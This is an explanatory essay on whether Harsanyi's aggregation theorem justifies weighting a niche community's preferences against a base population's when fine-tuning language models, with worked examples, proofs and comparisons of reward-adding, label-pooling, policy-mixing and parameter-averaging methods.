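# Does Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem Justify Linear Mixing of Preferences in Pluralistic Alignment?

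## The question and the background

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making AI systems serve people whose values differ. Developers who adapt a language model to a small community can pursue it by linear mixing. They give each possible answer one score for how well it suits the general public and another for how well it suits the community, then train the model on a weighted sum of the two. Researchers who justify adding the scores, rather than combining them another way, often cite a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions of rational choice and unanimity, a group's collective preference must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but there is disagreement about whether the theorem covers what developers do, since it concerns ideal preferences over gambles and developers work with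 annotators' choices between pairs of chatbot answers.

### A model for a small community

Suppose a developer wants to adapt a general assistant for observant Muslims. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, did something close to this in Qatar. Over about a year, seven experts in fields such as Islamic ethics and jurisprudence looked for prompts that existing models answered in ways that conflicted with an Islamic normative framework. They curated about 2,800 model answers and nearly 5,400 pairs of a better and a worse answer. Experts then compared the resulting models blind on 150 new prompts. They preferred the model trained on the curated answers in 51.3% of judgments and the baseline in 14.4%. Adding the pairs brought a smaller gain (28.0% against 20.9%), which may be due to chance. The team aimed at a framework drawn up by scholars and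 expressly did not try to represent Muslim opinion. A developer who wants to serve a community's own preferences has to collect those as well.

Small communities have some reason to want their own versions of language models. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) reports that 20 models on average ranked Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs highest and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics lowest, although individual models often differed on whether they ranked a given group high or low.

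The developer must decide how much weight to give the community's judgments relative to everyone else's. The proportions of the training data set this weight even if nobody states it. For *Jais 2* (2026), a family of open Arabic-centric models, developers curated more than 200,000 preference pairs. If they had added 5,400 specialist pairs to a set of that size, those pairs would have made up 2.6% of the total. Such proportions visibly affect a model's behavior. The developers of *Fanar* (2025), another Arabic-centric system, found that it sometimes answered in the wrong language and traced the problem to unequal numbers of Arabic and English pairs.

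Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) set such a share deliberately in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions where two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers, and trained three models on datasets in which the share of one group's answer ranged from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. When the models directly answered questions covered in training, they leaned further towards the better-represented group than the data did. When they reasoned first, they stayed close to the proportion in the data. So setting a group's share of the data does not by itself determine the group's influence on the model.

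### Utility, lotteries and the mixing weight

A utility function u assigns each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes a person likes better. Here, the outcomes are a model's responses to a prompt. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, so a language model that can give different responses to the same prompt is a lottery over responses. The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of L(x)·u(x) over all outcomes x, where L(x) is the probability of x.

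John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences over lotteries amount to maximizing such a sum exactly when they satisfy the four expected-utility axioms. The person must be able to rank any two lotteries (completeness), and the rankings must not be circular (transitivity). No outcome may be so good or bad that a low enough probability cannot offset it (continuity). Mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must not change how the person ranks them (independence). *Measure of Morality* (2025) explains that these axioms fix the utility function only up to a positive affine transformation, so u and 3u + 5 represent the same preferences.

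The base population is the broad set of people whose preferences a general model is trained to serve. The niche group is the small group whose preferences the developer blends with theirs. It may lie inside the base population, in which case its members enter the blend twice, or outside it. Write U_B for the base population's utility and U_N for the niche group's. Linear mixing scores each outcome x by

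$$U_\lambda(x) = (1-\lambda)\,U_B(x) + \lambda\,U_N(x),$$

where λ, the mixing weight, is a number between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose a user asks how to pay for a house. Response A compares ordinary mortgages. Response B rules out interest on religious grounds and describes only interest-free finance. Response C covers both kinds of finance and explains the religious objection to interest. The scores below use invented utilities.

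| Response | U_B | U_N | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary mortgages | 1.0 | 0.0 | **0.80** | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B: interest-free only | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | **0.80** |
| C: both, explained | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | **0.65** | 0.62 |

Response A wins while λ is below one third, B wins above about 0.64, and C wins in between.

There are other ways to balance a small group against the mainstream. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) trained scoring models for seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and Israel. They weighted each of a country's preference pairs by how far a general-purpose scoring model disagreed with it, so that pairs with mild disagreement kept most of their weight and pairs with strong disagreement lost nearly all of it. The tuned version of their method also discarded pairs on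 which the country and the general model agreed. In one set of tests, it scored 63.4 on average on the countries' own preferences, against 62.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. The gain is small, but the method is a real alternative to a constant λ because it lets a country's influence vary from question to question. A developer who prefers a constant λ therefore needs a reason.

### How preference fine-tuning works

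Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard procedure, which begins with a model that has already learned to follow instructions. For a prompt x the developer obtains two responses, and an annotator picks the better one. (For *Jais 2* another language model did the picking.) The developer then fits a reward model, a function r(x, y) that scores response y to prompt x, so that its scores predict the picks. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model:

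$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting means choosing the r that makes the recorded picks most probable under this formula. The formula assumes one reward function behind all the picks, so if annotators really disagree, fitting still reduces their different preferences to a single function.

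In the last step the developer trains the policy, written π(y | x), which is the probability that the language model gives response y to prompt x. Training raises the expected reward but charges the policy for moving away from a reference model π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this step:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \text{with solution} \quad \pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

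KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, and β sets the weight of the penalty for drifting from π_ref. (Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse of this weight.) Direct preference optimization, which both *Jais 2* and *Fanar* use, fits the policy to the pairs in one step without a separate reward model.

Because of the penalty, the mixing weight does not by itself determine how often the niche group gets the answer it wants. Suppose the reference model answers the house question with A 60% of the time, C 30% and B 10%, and the developer uses the mixed score at λ = 0.5 as the reward. With β = 0.1, the trained policy gives C 66% of the time, A 29% and B 5%. A and B have identical scores, but A is still six times as frequent as B because it was six times as frequent in the reference model.

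### Three kinds of pluralism

A blended score is one of several things a developer might want from a model that serves people who disagree. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three kinds of pluralism:

- **Overton pluralism**: the model presents the whole spectrum of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. This suits advice, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a bad decision produces false balance.
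- **Steerable pluralism**: the model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a culture or a school of thought. This suits customization. Broadly drawn perspectives can turn into stereotypes.
- **Distributional pluralism**: the model gives each answer as often as a reference population would. This suits simulated surveys, and it also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

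Linear mixing aims at none of these directly. If 80% of a population would give answer A to the house question and 20% would give B, a distributional model gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. At λ = 0.2, that model has a mixed score of 0.68, while a model that always gives A scores 0.80. Without a KL penalty, maximizing the mixed score therefore produces a model that never gives the minority's answer. Response C looks like Overton pluralism, but it scores highest at λ = 0.5 only because both groups happen to like it fairly well.

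The distinction is easy to lose because weighted sums also appear elsewhere. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) presents a system that attaches small community models to a large one. In its distributional mode, the system averages the communities' answer probabilities, with weights such as each party's share of registered voters. Harsanyi's theorem is about sums of utilities, so it does not directly support this averaging of probabilities.

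### Who appeals to Harsanyi

Some people favour averaging without offering an argument. *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as wanting ChatGPT to "reflect that weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view", and reports the reply that moral traditions often contradict one another. Writers cite Harsanyi's theorem when they want a firmer basis for averaging.

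Mennen's forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* makes the boldest use of the theorem. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Mennen assumes that every person and the AI satisfy the expected-utility axioms, that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, and that at least one such unanimous preference exists. The theorem then implies that the AI maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities. Mennen writes that readers who dislike sums had "better learn to like it", because any other rule can lead the AI to a choice that is worse for everybody.

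The house question illustrates Mennen's point. Suppose the model cannot produce C but can refuse to answer, and a refusal has a utility of 0.1 for each group. A developer who cares about equality scores each response by the utility of whichever group likes it less. A and B each score 0 and the refusal scores 0.1, so the developer prefers a certain refusal to a coin flip between A and B. But both groups would prefer the coin flip, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5.

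One commenter replied that anyone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion should be free to reject a premise, and pointed out an unstated premise that the set of people and their preferences are fixed. Mennen agreed and added this premise to the post.

In *The Sign Estimator*, a paper on fine-tuning, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) appeal to Harsanyi's theorem more briefly. They want to recover a population's average utility from pairwise choices, and they justify that target by the theorem, whose axioms they call widely accepted. Their version also requires the collective preference to treat users symmetrically, which gives everyone equal weight. A developer who wants to give a niche group more weight than its share of users therefore cannot rely on that version. They note in a footnote that the theorem requires utilities over lotteries, while theirs are over outcomes known for certain.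 This gap deserves more than a footnote, because the theorem uses choices between lotteries to measure strength of preference.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, allow unequal weights, so their use of the theorem is the closest to linear mixing. They write that restricting attention to "weighted sums of individual utilities is itself justified" by Harsanyi's result. However, they also study training rules that maximize the plain sum within limits on the harm to any person or group.

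In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against maximizing aggregate preferences, which they list among the standard assumptions of alignment work. They think AI systems should instead follow norms that the people affected negotiate for each role a system plays. If they are right, how preferences are combined matters much less, because developers should not be maximizing a combination of them.

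### The argument, premise by premise

None of these writers sets out the full argument for blending a niche group with a base population. Put together from what they say and what a developer needs, it runs:

1. **Suitable utilities.** The base population and the niche group each have preferences over lotteries that satisfy the expected-utility axioms, so U_B and U_N exist.
2. **A rational blend.** The blended preference that guides the model should satisfy the same axioms.
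3. **The Pareto condition.** The blended preference should follow any preference or indifference that both groups share.
4. **Harsanyi's theorem.** If premises 1 to 3 hold, the blended utility is a weighted sum of U_B and U_N, plus a constant.
5. **A common scale.** There is a justified way to compare one group's gain with the other's loss, so that the weights have a definite meaning.
6. **A justified weight.** The developer has good grounds for choosing a particular λ.
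7. **Faithful training.** The training method measures U_B and U_N and optimizes their weighted sum.

**Conclusion.** The developer should score outcomes by (1−λ)U_B + λU_N and train the model on that score.

Premise 4 is a mathematical result. Premise 1 is stronger than Harsanyi's own assumption, because the members in his theorem are individual people, while the two terms here represent groups whose members may disagree. Premise 5 is needed because utility functions have no natural unit. In the house example, tripling every U_N leaves the niche group's preferences unchanged, but at λ = 0.2 it changes the winner from A to C.

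Premises 1 to 4 also leave λ entirely open. A developer who sets it at 0.01 and one who sets it at 0.99 both satisfy the premises, but they would train models to give opposite answers about the mortgage.

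## What Harsanyi's theorem proves and leaves open

Harsanyi (1955) gave a proof of the theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Peitler and Schlag (2024) say in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that this proof contains a mistake, but later economists published several correct ones. Linear mixing has only two parties, and the proof for two parties is short.

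### The theorem and its proof

Let W be the utility function of the blended preference, and write U_B(p), U_N(p) and W(p) for the expected utilities of a lottery p. All three use the same probabilities. The theorem needs a condition known as Pareto indifference: if both groups are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the blended preference. In symbols,

$$U_B(p)=U_B(q)\ \text{ and }\ U_N(p)=U_N(q)\quad\Rightarrow\quad W(p)=W(q).$$

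It follows that there are numbers a, b and c such that, for every outcome x,

$$W(x) = a\,U_B(x) + b\,U_N(x) + c.$$

The constant c does not affect any choice. If a and b are nonnegative and not both zero, dividing by a + b turns the formula into linear mixing with λ = b/(a + b).

To prove this, plot each lottery p as the point (U_B(p), U_N(p)). If two lotteries map to the same point, both groups are indifferent between them, so W must be the same for both. W therefore depends only on the point, so W(p) = f(U_B(p), U_N(p)) for some function f. So far f could be almost anything, such as the smaller of the two utilities or their product.

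The expected-utility axioms narrow it down. Take two lotteries p and q and run p with probability t and q otherwise. Because U_B and U_N are expected utilities, the mixture lands on the straight line between the points for p and q, a fraction t of the way from q to p. Because W is an expected utility too, its value for the mixture is tW(p) + (1−t)W(q). So for any two points s and s′ that lotteries can reach,

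$$f\big(ts + (1-t)s'\big) = t\,f(s) + (1-t)\,f(s').$$

D'Aspremont and Mongin (2018), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, call such a function mixture-preserving. On a convex set, which is a set that contains the whole line between any two of its points, the mixture-preserving functions are exactly the affine ones, of the form au + bv + c. In two dimensions this is easy to check. Choose three reachable points that do not lie on one line, and find the a, b and c that match f at those points. The match extends to the whole triangle between them, since every point in it is a mixture of the corners. It also extends to any reachable point outside the triangle, because f is linear along the line from that point into the triangle and we already know its values on part of that line. (If all the reachable points lie on one line, two of them are enough.)

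The house question from the previous section shows how little freedom this leaves. Response A has utilities of 1 for the base population and 0 for the niche group, B has 0 and 1, and C has 0.7 and 0.6. Add a response D in a language the user cannot read, with a utility of 0 for both groups. Now compare two lotteries:

- C with probability 10/13 and D with probability 3/13.
- A with probability 7/13 and B with probability 6/13.

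Each lottery gives the base population an expected utility of 7/13 and the niche group 6/13. Both groups are indifferent between the lotteries, so the two must also tie in the blended preference, which means 10W(C) + 3W(D) = 7W(A) + 6W(B). If a developer sets W(A) = 0.8, W(B) = 0.2 and W(D) = 0, then W(C) must be 0.68, the score C had at λ = 0.2. Peitler and Schlag prove the general theorem similarly, by finding such a pair of lotteries for every outcome whose utilities depend on those of the others.

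The same reasoning works for any number of members. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) treats each utility function as a list of numbers, one for each outcome, and isolates the part of W that no weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant can reproduce. If that part were not zero, shifting a little probability between outcomes in proportion to it would change the expected value of W but no member's expected utility, which contradicts Pareto indifference.

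Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the addition comes from. Suppose Ann gets either an apple or a coconut, Bob gets either a strawberry or a coconut, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a coin flip decides whether Ann gets the apple and Bob the strawberry, or both get coconuts. In another, it decides whether Ann gets the apple and Bob a coconut, or Bob gets the strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each person has a 50% chance of the fruit they prefer in both lotteries, so the lotteries are equally good for each of them. The Pareto condition then makes the lotteries equally good overall. So, measured from the outcome in which both get coconuts, the value of benefiting both people equals the value of benefiting Ann alone plus the value of benefiting Bob alone.

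The egalitarian objection to the theorem also applies at this step. Many people would prefer the first lottery because it never leaves one person better off than the other, but under the theorem's premises that preference is a mistake.

The numbers in the sum have to be expected-utility functions. Squaring every U_N keeps the niche group's ranking of single responses, but C's utility drops from 0.6 to 0.36 and the squared numbers no longer represent the group's preferences over lotteries. The blend is then not a weighted sum of U_B and the squared numbers. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, makes this point about a rival family of theorems, which allow sums of transformed utilities. If the input and output utilities are all expected-utility functions, the transformation must be linear. Amartya Sen and John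 Weymark start from the same fact when they question whether such numbers measure well-being.

### Which unanimity condition gives which weights

Pareto indifference does not prevent negative weights. Hänni notes that minus the sum of everyone's utilities satisfies it. With weights of −0.8 and −0.2, the best answer to the house question is D, the one nobody can read. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, condenses Weymark's results on stronger conditions into a single theorem:

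| Condition | What it requires of the blended preference | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Indifference whenever both groups are indifferent | Any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto | p is at least as good as q whenever both groups think so | Can be chosen nonnegative |
| Strong Pareto | Semistrong Pareto, and p is strictly better if at least one group also strictly prefers it | Can be chosen positive |

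Comparing C with a lottery that gives a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of D shows why. The base population is indifferent, since each is worth 0.7 to it, but the niche group values C at 0.6 and the lottery at 0. The blended score of C therefore exceeds the lottery's by 0.6b. Semistrong Pareto requires C to be at least as good as the lottery, so b cannot be negative, and strong Pareto requires C to be strictly better, so b must be positive. Comparing C with a lottery that gives a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of D yields the same results for a.

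According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi used the indifference version in 1955 and suggested the strong one in a footnote. Pitis, writing about artificial agents, deliberately keeps the indifference version. Pitis argues that if everybody except a sociopath is indifferent, the collective preference may reasonably be the opposite of the sociopath's. A developer who blends in a niche group to serve it has no reason to give it a negative weight, and should adopt one of the stronger conditions. These differ only at the extreme values of λ. Semistrong Pareto permits λ = 0, which ignores the niche group altogether, while strong Pareto rules it out. But λ = 0.000001 satisfies strong Pareto, so even this condition gives a niche group hardly any protection.

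*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* starts from a different condition, that the AI must prefer p to q whenever everyone strictly prefers p. At first sight this leaves the developer free to break ties. Suppose there is a shorter version of A that both groups like exactly as much as A, and the developer adds a bonus of 0.1 for brevity to a mixed score with λ = 0.2. The long version then scores 0.8 and the short one 0.9. Nobody seems to lose by it. But compare these two lotteries:

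- The long version with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.1.
- The short version with probability 0.9 and D with probability 0.1.

Both groups strictly prefer the first, because they like C better than D and do not care about length. The developer's score is 0.788 for the first and 0.81 for the second, so the tie-breaker leads to a choice that both groups oppose. Mennen uses this argument to derive Pareto indifference from the strict condition, and it works whenever there is at least one pair of outcomes, like C and D, that everyone ranks the same way. The argument also rules out negative weights.

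Developers want things from a model that its users may not care about, such as brevity or a consistent style, so it is useful to know how far small violations of the Pareto condition can move the collective utility from a weighted sum. Suppose that whenever everyone finds p at least as good as q, the collective utility of p is at most ε below that of q. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that some sum of the individual utilities with nonnegative weights, plus a constant, is then within ε/2 of the collective utility for every lottery. With the brevity bonus, the largest violation is the 0.1 difference between the two versions of A, so 0.8U_B + 0.2U_N + 0.05 is always within 0.05 of the developer's score. The guarantee is weak if the developer's own concerns have a large effect on the score, because when ε is as big as the whole range of the collective utility,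 a constant alone would satisfy it.

### When the weights are not unique

Suppose the model can give only A or B. The groups' interests are then directly opposed, with U_N = 1 − U_B, and

$$a\,U_B + b\,U_N = (a-b)\,U_B + b.$$

The ranking depends only on the difference between the weights, so weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give the same ranking as 0.6 and 0, or 1.0 and 0.4. Any λ below 0.5 selects A, and any λ above 0.5 selects B. A developer who announces λ = 0.4 as a concession to the niche group therefore still selects A on this question, just as with λ = 0.

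The weights are unique, up to a common factor, under a condition called independent prospects: for each party, there are two lotteries that the party ranks differently and everyone else ranks equally. The comparisons of C with lotteries over A and D, and over B and D, meet this condition, so when all four responses are available, different values of λ represent different preferences. D'Aspremont and Mongin report that Harsanyi's proof implicitly assumed independent prospects, and that later work showed the condition is unnecessary for the sum itself, though uniqueness still depends on it.

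Overlapping groups create a related ambiguity. Suppose the niche group makes up 10% of the base population and U_B is the population's average, so that U_B = 0.9U_R + 0.1U_N, where U_R is the average utility of everyone else. Then

$$0.8\,U_B + 0.2\,U_N = 0.72\,U_R + 0.28\,U_N.$$

One developer may correctly describe this blend as λ = 0.2 and another as λ = 0.28, so a value of λ means little unless the developer also states what the other term contains.

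### The theorem does not supply λ

The premises do not determine λ, even where the weights are unique, because the theorem's converse also holds. Any sum with positive weights satisfies the expected-utility axioms and strong Pareto. For the house question, the premises rule out D as the best response, but A, B or C could be best, depending on λ.

Peitler and Schlag therefore start from Harsanyi's result and add axioms to determine the weights. One axiom, anonymity, requires symmetry between people and so rules out extra weight for a niche group. Aouad and colleagues require the same symmetry. Harsanyi's own case for equal weights also needs more than the theorem.

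A group's weight depends on the scale of its utilities. If someone multiplies U_N by 10, its weight must fall to a tenth to keep the blend the same. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 then become 0.8 and 0.02, which gives λ ≈ 0.024 once they are normalized to sum to 1.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk extend this argument. Since the unit of each scale is arbitrary, we can build the weights into the scales and write any blend with positive weights as an unweighted sum. For example, if V_B = 0.8U_B and V_N = 0.2U_N, then the blend at λ = 0.2 is V_B + V_N, which has equal weights. Claims that a blend treats two groups equally, or gives one of them a fifth of the influence, are therefore meaningless until someone justifies a common scale.

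### The theorem covers one set of preferences at a time

The premises cover two groups with one fixed utility function each. Suppose a developer sets λ at 0.2 this year, surveys both groups again next year, finds that the niche group likes C more than before, and sets λ at 0.6. The blend satisfies every premise in both years. The theorem doesn't require λ to stay the same when preferences change, so it cannot by itself justify a standing policy of "20% for the community".

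Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem permits weights that depend on the very utilities they multiply, whereas utilitarians hold that the weights are the same whatever people want. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, accepts the objection and repairs the argument. Mongin considers a rule that assigns a collective preference to every possible combination of individual utility functions, instead of considering just one collective preference. The rule must satisfy Pareto indifference, and the collective preferences it assigns must obey the expected-utility axioms. Under a further independence condition, the ranking of two outcomes may depend only on people's utilities for those two. With at least three outcomes, these conditions imply that the same weights apply to all combinations of utilities.

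A developer with a constant λ needs this result, but it depends on a common scale for comparing people's utilities. Suppose the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the niche group's utilities triple. The rule keeps the weights and now counts the group's gains three times as heavily, although 3U_N and U_N represent the same preferences. That makes sense only if the larger numbers mean that the group's members now care more, which requires a scale that measures how much they care. In d'Aspremont and Mongin's version, the independence axiom for the collective preference is equivalent to a condition that economists use to express comparisons of one person's gain with another's loss. Mongin's repair therefore justifies a constant λ only for a developer who already has premise 5 of the argument, the common scale.

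### One prompt or all prompts

The theorem applies to whatever set of outcomes the developer chooses, which so far has been the set of responses to one prompt. A developer can repeat the argument for each prompt, but then each prompt gets its own weights, and the argument doesn't require the weights for different prompts to be related. This may seem like an advantage, since it would allow a religious community more influence on religious questions than on others.

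The trouble appears when we look at two prompts together. Suppose users ask two questions equally often: the house question and one about dividing an inheritance. The developer uses λ = 0.2 for the house question and λ = 0.8 for the inheritance question. For the inheritance question, response E explains only the religious rules, and response F also explains civil law. The utilities are again invented.

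| Prompt | λ | Response | U_B | U_N | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.2 | A: ordinary mortgages | 1.0 | 0.0 | **0.80** |
| House | 0.2 | C: both, explained | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| Inheritance | 0.8 | E: religious rules only | 0.0 | 1.0 | **0.80** |
| Inheritance | 0.8 | F: both, explained | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.68 |

The model answers with A and E, which gives each group an average utility of 0.5. Answering with C and F would give each group 0.65. Each of the model's answers satisfies the Pareto condition when its prompt is considered alone, but both groups would prefer a model that answers with C and F.

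A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gives a medical example of the same effect. Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, and Bob values them at 100 and 150. Both prefer the breast cancer cure. But if Alice's opinion counts double on breast cancer and Bob's counts double on prostate cancer, the prostate cancer cure wins by 210 to 180.

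To rule out such results, the developer must define outcomes more broadly, so that lotteries range over the model's behavior across prompts, and apply the Pareto condition to those lotteries. The theorem then yields one pair of weights for all prompts. Pitis uses outcomes of this kind. In that setup, a lottery covers both an agent's starting state and the policy it follows, and the same weights apply "regardless of state and policy". For a chatbot that answers a single question, the starting state is the prompt.

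With a constant λ, the developer can still use the utility function to represent that a community cares more about some subjects than others. If the niche group has much more at stake in inheritance than in mortgages, the utility gap between its best and worst answers should be wider for inheritance. Comparing two responses to the same prompt doesn't measure this difference, so the developer needs to ask annotators another kind of question, such as whether they would accept a worse answer about mortgages in exchange for a better one about inheritance.

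### Every efficient policy maximizes some sum

A second result also connects the Pareto condition with weighted sums, without assuming that the blended preference obeys the expected-utility axioms. A policy is Pareto-efficient if no other available policy is better for one group without being worse for the other. If the utility pairs of all available policies form a convex set, then every efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of the two groups' utilities, with nonnegative weights that are not both zero.

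The proof is geometric. The points that are better for both groups than the chosen policy form a quadrant above and to the right of it, and no available policy lies inside. A straight line can always separate two convex sets that do not overlap. This line passes through the chosen policy and cannot slope upwards, or it would cut into the quadrant. The direction perpendicular to the line gives the weights. With more than two groups, the line becomes a hyperplane, hence the name "supporting hyperplane theorem".

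If the set of achievable utilities is convex, every efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of the groups' utilities. The set is convex if the model can randomize freely between responses, because every mixture of two policies is then also a policy. It may not be convex if the model must always give the same answer. Suppose such a model can choose only A, B or a compromise with a utility of 0.4 for each group. The compromise is efficient, since switching to A or B would hurt one group, but no λ selects it, because its weighted sum is always 0.4 and the better of A and B always scores at least 0.5. Nascimento notes that some efficient points do not maximize any sum with strictly positive weights. If the set is convex, such a point still maximizes a sum that gives one group no weight. These points can occur where the set has a curved edge, but not if the set is a polygon, which it is when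 there are finitely many responses and the model can randomize freely.

A developer who will accept only efficient policies, and whose model can randomize, can look for candidates by varying λ from 0 to 1, because every efficient policy is best or tied for best at some value of λ. This does not imply that the developer should rank policies by a weighted sum.

A developer might want the worse-off group to do as well as possible. For the house question, with A, B, C and D available, the best policy is then to give C with probability 10/11 and B with probability 1/11, so that each group has a utility of 7/11, or about 0.64. This policy is efficient, and it maximizes the mixed score at λ = 7/11. But at that λ, always giving B has the same mixed score, even though it leaves the base population with nothing and the developer considers it far worse.

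Commenters on Mennen's post discuss a starker case of such a tie. One agent wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants 90% turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning, so both would prefer a coin flip to a fight. A sum that gives them equal weight rates the coin flip no higher than certain victory for one side, but the losing side would be better off fighting than accepting that victory. One of them suggests flipping a coin first and then building an AI that maximizes whichever utility function wins. The reply is that the fairness would then come from the coin, not from the AI's utility function.

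The weights in the geometric result also depend on which policies are available. If C becomes unavailable, the same egalitarian developer flips a coin between A and B, and the λ that fits this choice is 0.5 instead of 7/11. Under Harsanyi's premises, the blended preference and λ do not change when a response becomes unavailable.

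## Four ways to blend preferences in training

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a score for outcomes, but a developer still has to train a model to maximize that score. Developers use "mixing" for at least four operations: adding the outputs of two reward models, pooling two groups' preference labels, choosing at random between two finished policies, and averaging the parameters of two models. Only adding rewards reliably computes the weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem.

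A small example shows how the four methods differ. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, y and z. Everyone in the base population prefers y by 1 unit (U_B is 1 for y and 0 for z), everyone in the niche group prefers z by 5 units (U_N is 0 for y and 5 for z), and λ is 0.2. Assume that the units are comparable, that annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts from these gaps, and that the reference model gives each response half the time. The mixed score is 0.8 for y and 1.0 for z, so the gap (y minus z) is −0.2 and linear mixing favors z.

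The table shows how often the final model answers y under each operation, for two values of β, the weight of the KL penalty.

| Operation | What the developer combines | Share of y, β = 1 | Share of y, β = 0.1 | Harsanyi sum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding rewards | Two reward models | 45% | 12% | Yes |
| Pooling labels | Two sets of annotators' choices | 59% | 97% | Roughly, if preferences are weak |
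| Choosing at random | Two policies, one drawn per query | 59% | 80% | No |
| Averaging parameters | Two models' parameters | Depends on the network | Depends on the network | Not in general |

### Adding rewards

Here the developer fits one reward model to the base population's choices and another to the niche group's, then trains a policy on the weighted sum of the two. In the example, base annotators pick y 73.1% of the time and niche annotators pick it 0.7% of the time, so the fitted reward gaps are 1 and −5. The developer can recover both gaps because the two groups' labels are kept separate and the members of each group agree with one another.

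The resulting policy has a simple form. Let π_base and π_niche be the policies that the developer would get by training on U_B alone and on U_N alone, with the same reference model and the same β. By the solution given earlier for training with a KL penalty,

$$\pi_{\text{base}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{U_B/\beta}, \qquad \pi_{\text{niche}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{U_N/\beta}.$$

Put the mixed score into the same solution and split π_ref into π_ref^(1−λ) times π_ref^λ:

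$$\pi_\lambda \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{[(1-\lambda)U_B+\lambda U_N]/\beta} \;=\; \big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{U_B/\beta}\big)^{1-\lambda}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{U_N/\beta}\big)^{\lambda} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}^{\,1-\lambda}\;\pi_{\text{niche}}^{\,\lambda}.$$

This is a log-linear combination, meaning that the logarithm of the blended policy is the weighted average of the two policies' logarithms, up to a constant for each prompt. An appendix to *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) derives the same relationship for any number of rewards. In the example with β = 1, the log-odds of y are 1 under the base policy and −5 under the niche policy. Their weighted average is −0.2, so the blended policy produces y 45% of the time.

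Multiplying policies can make a compromise answer common even when each policy rarely gives it. In the earlier house example with β = 0.1, a policy trained only for the base population gives C, the answer that covers both kinds of finance, 2% of the time, and one trained only for the niche group gives it 5% of the time. Their log-linear combination at λ = 0.5 gives C 66% of the time, because each policy almost never gives the other's most likely answer.

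A developer who already has both policies therefore doesn't need to train a third. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) run the finished models side by side. For each next token (a word or part of a word), they raise each model's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiply the results and pick the token with the highest product. This only approximates the formula, which holds for whole responses, because choosing the best token at each step may not produce the best response.

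They tested the method on 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models that they had trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. With equal weights on all three, the overall reward was 12.8% higher than with parameter averaging. Training directly on the summed rewards gave a better trade-off between harmlessness and humor, but it takes a new training run for every set of weights. Like most work on these methods, the tests combined qualities of a response instead of the preferences of different groups, though the mathematics is the same in both cases.

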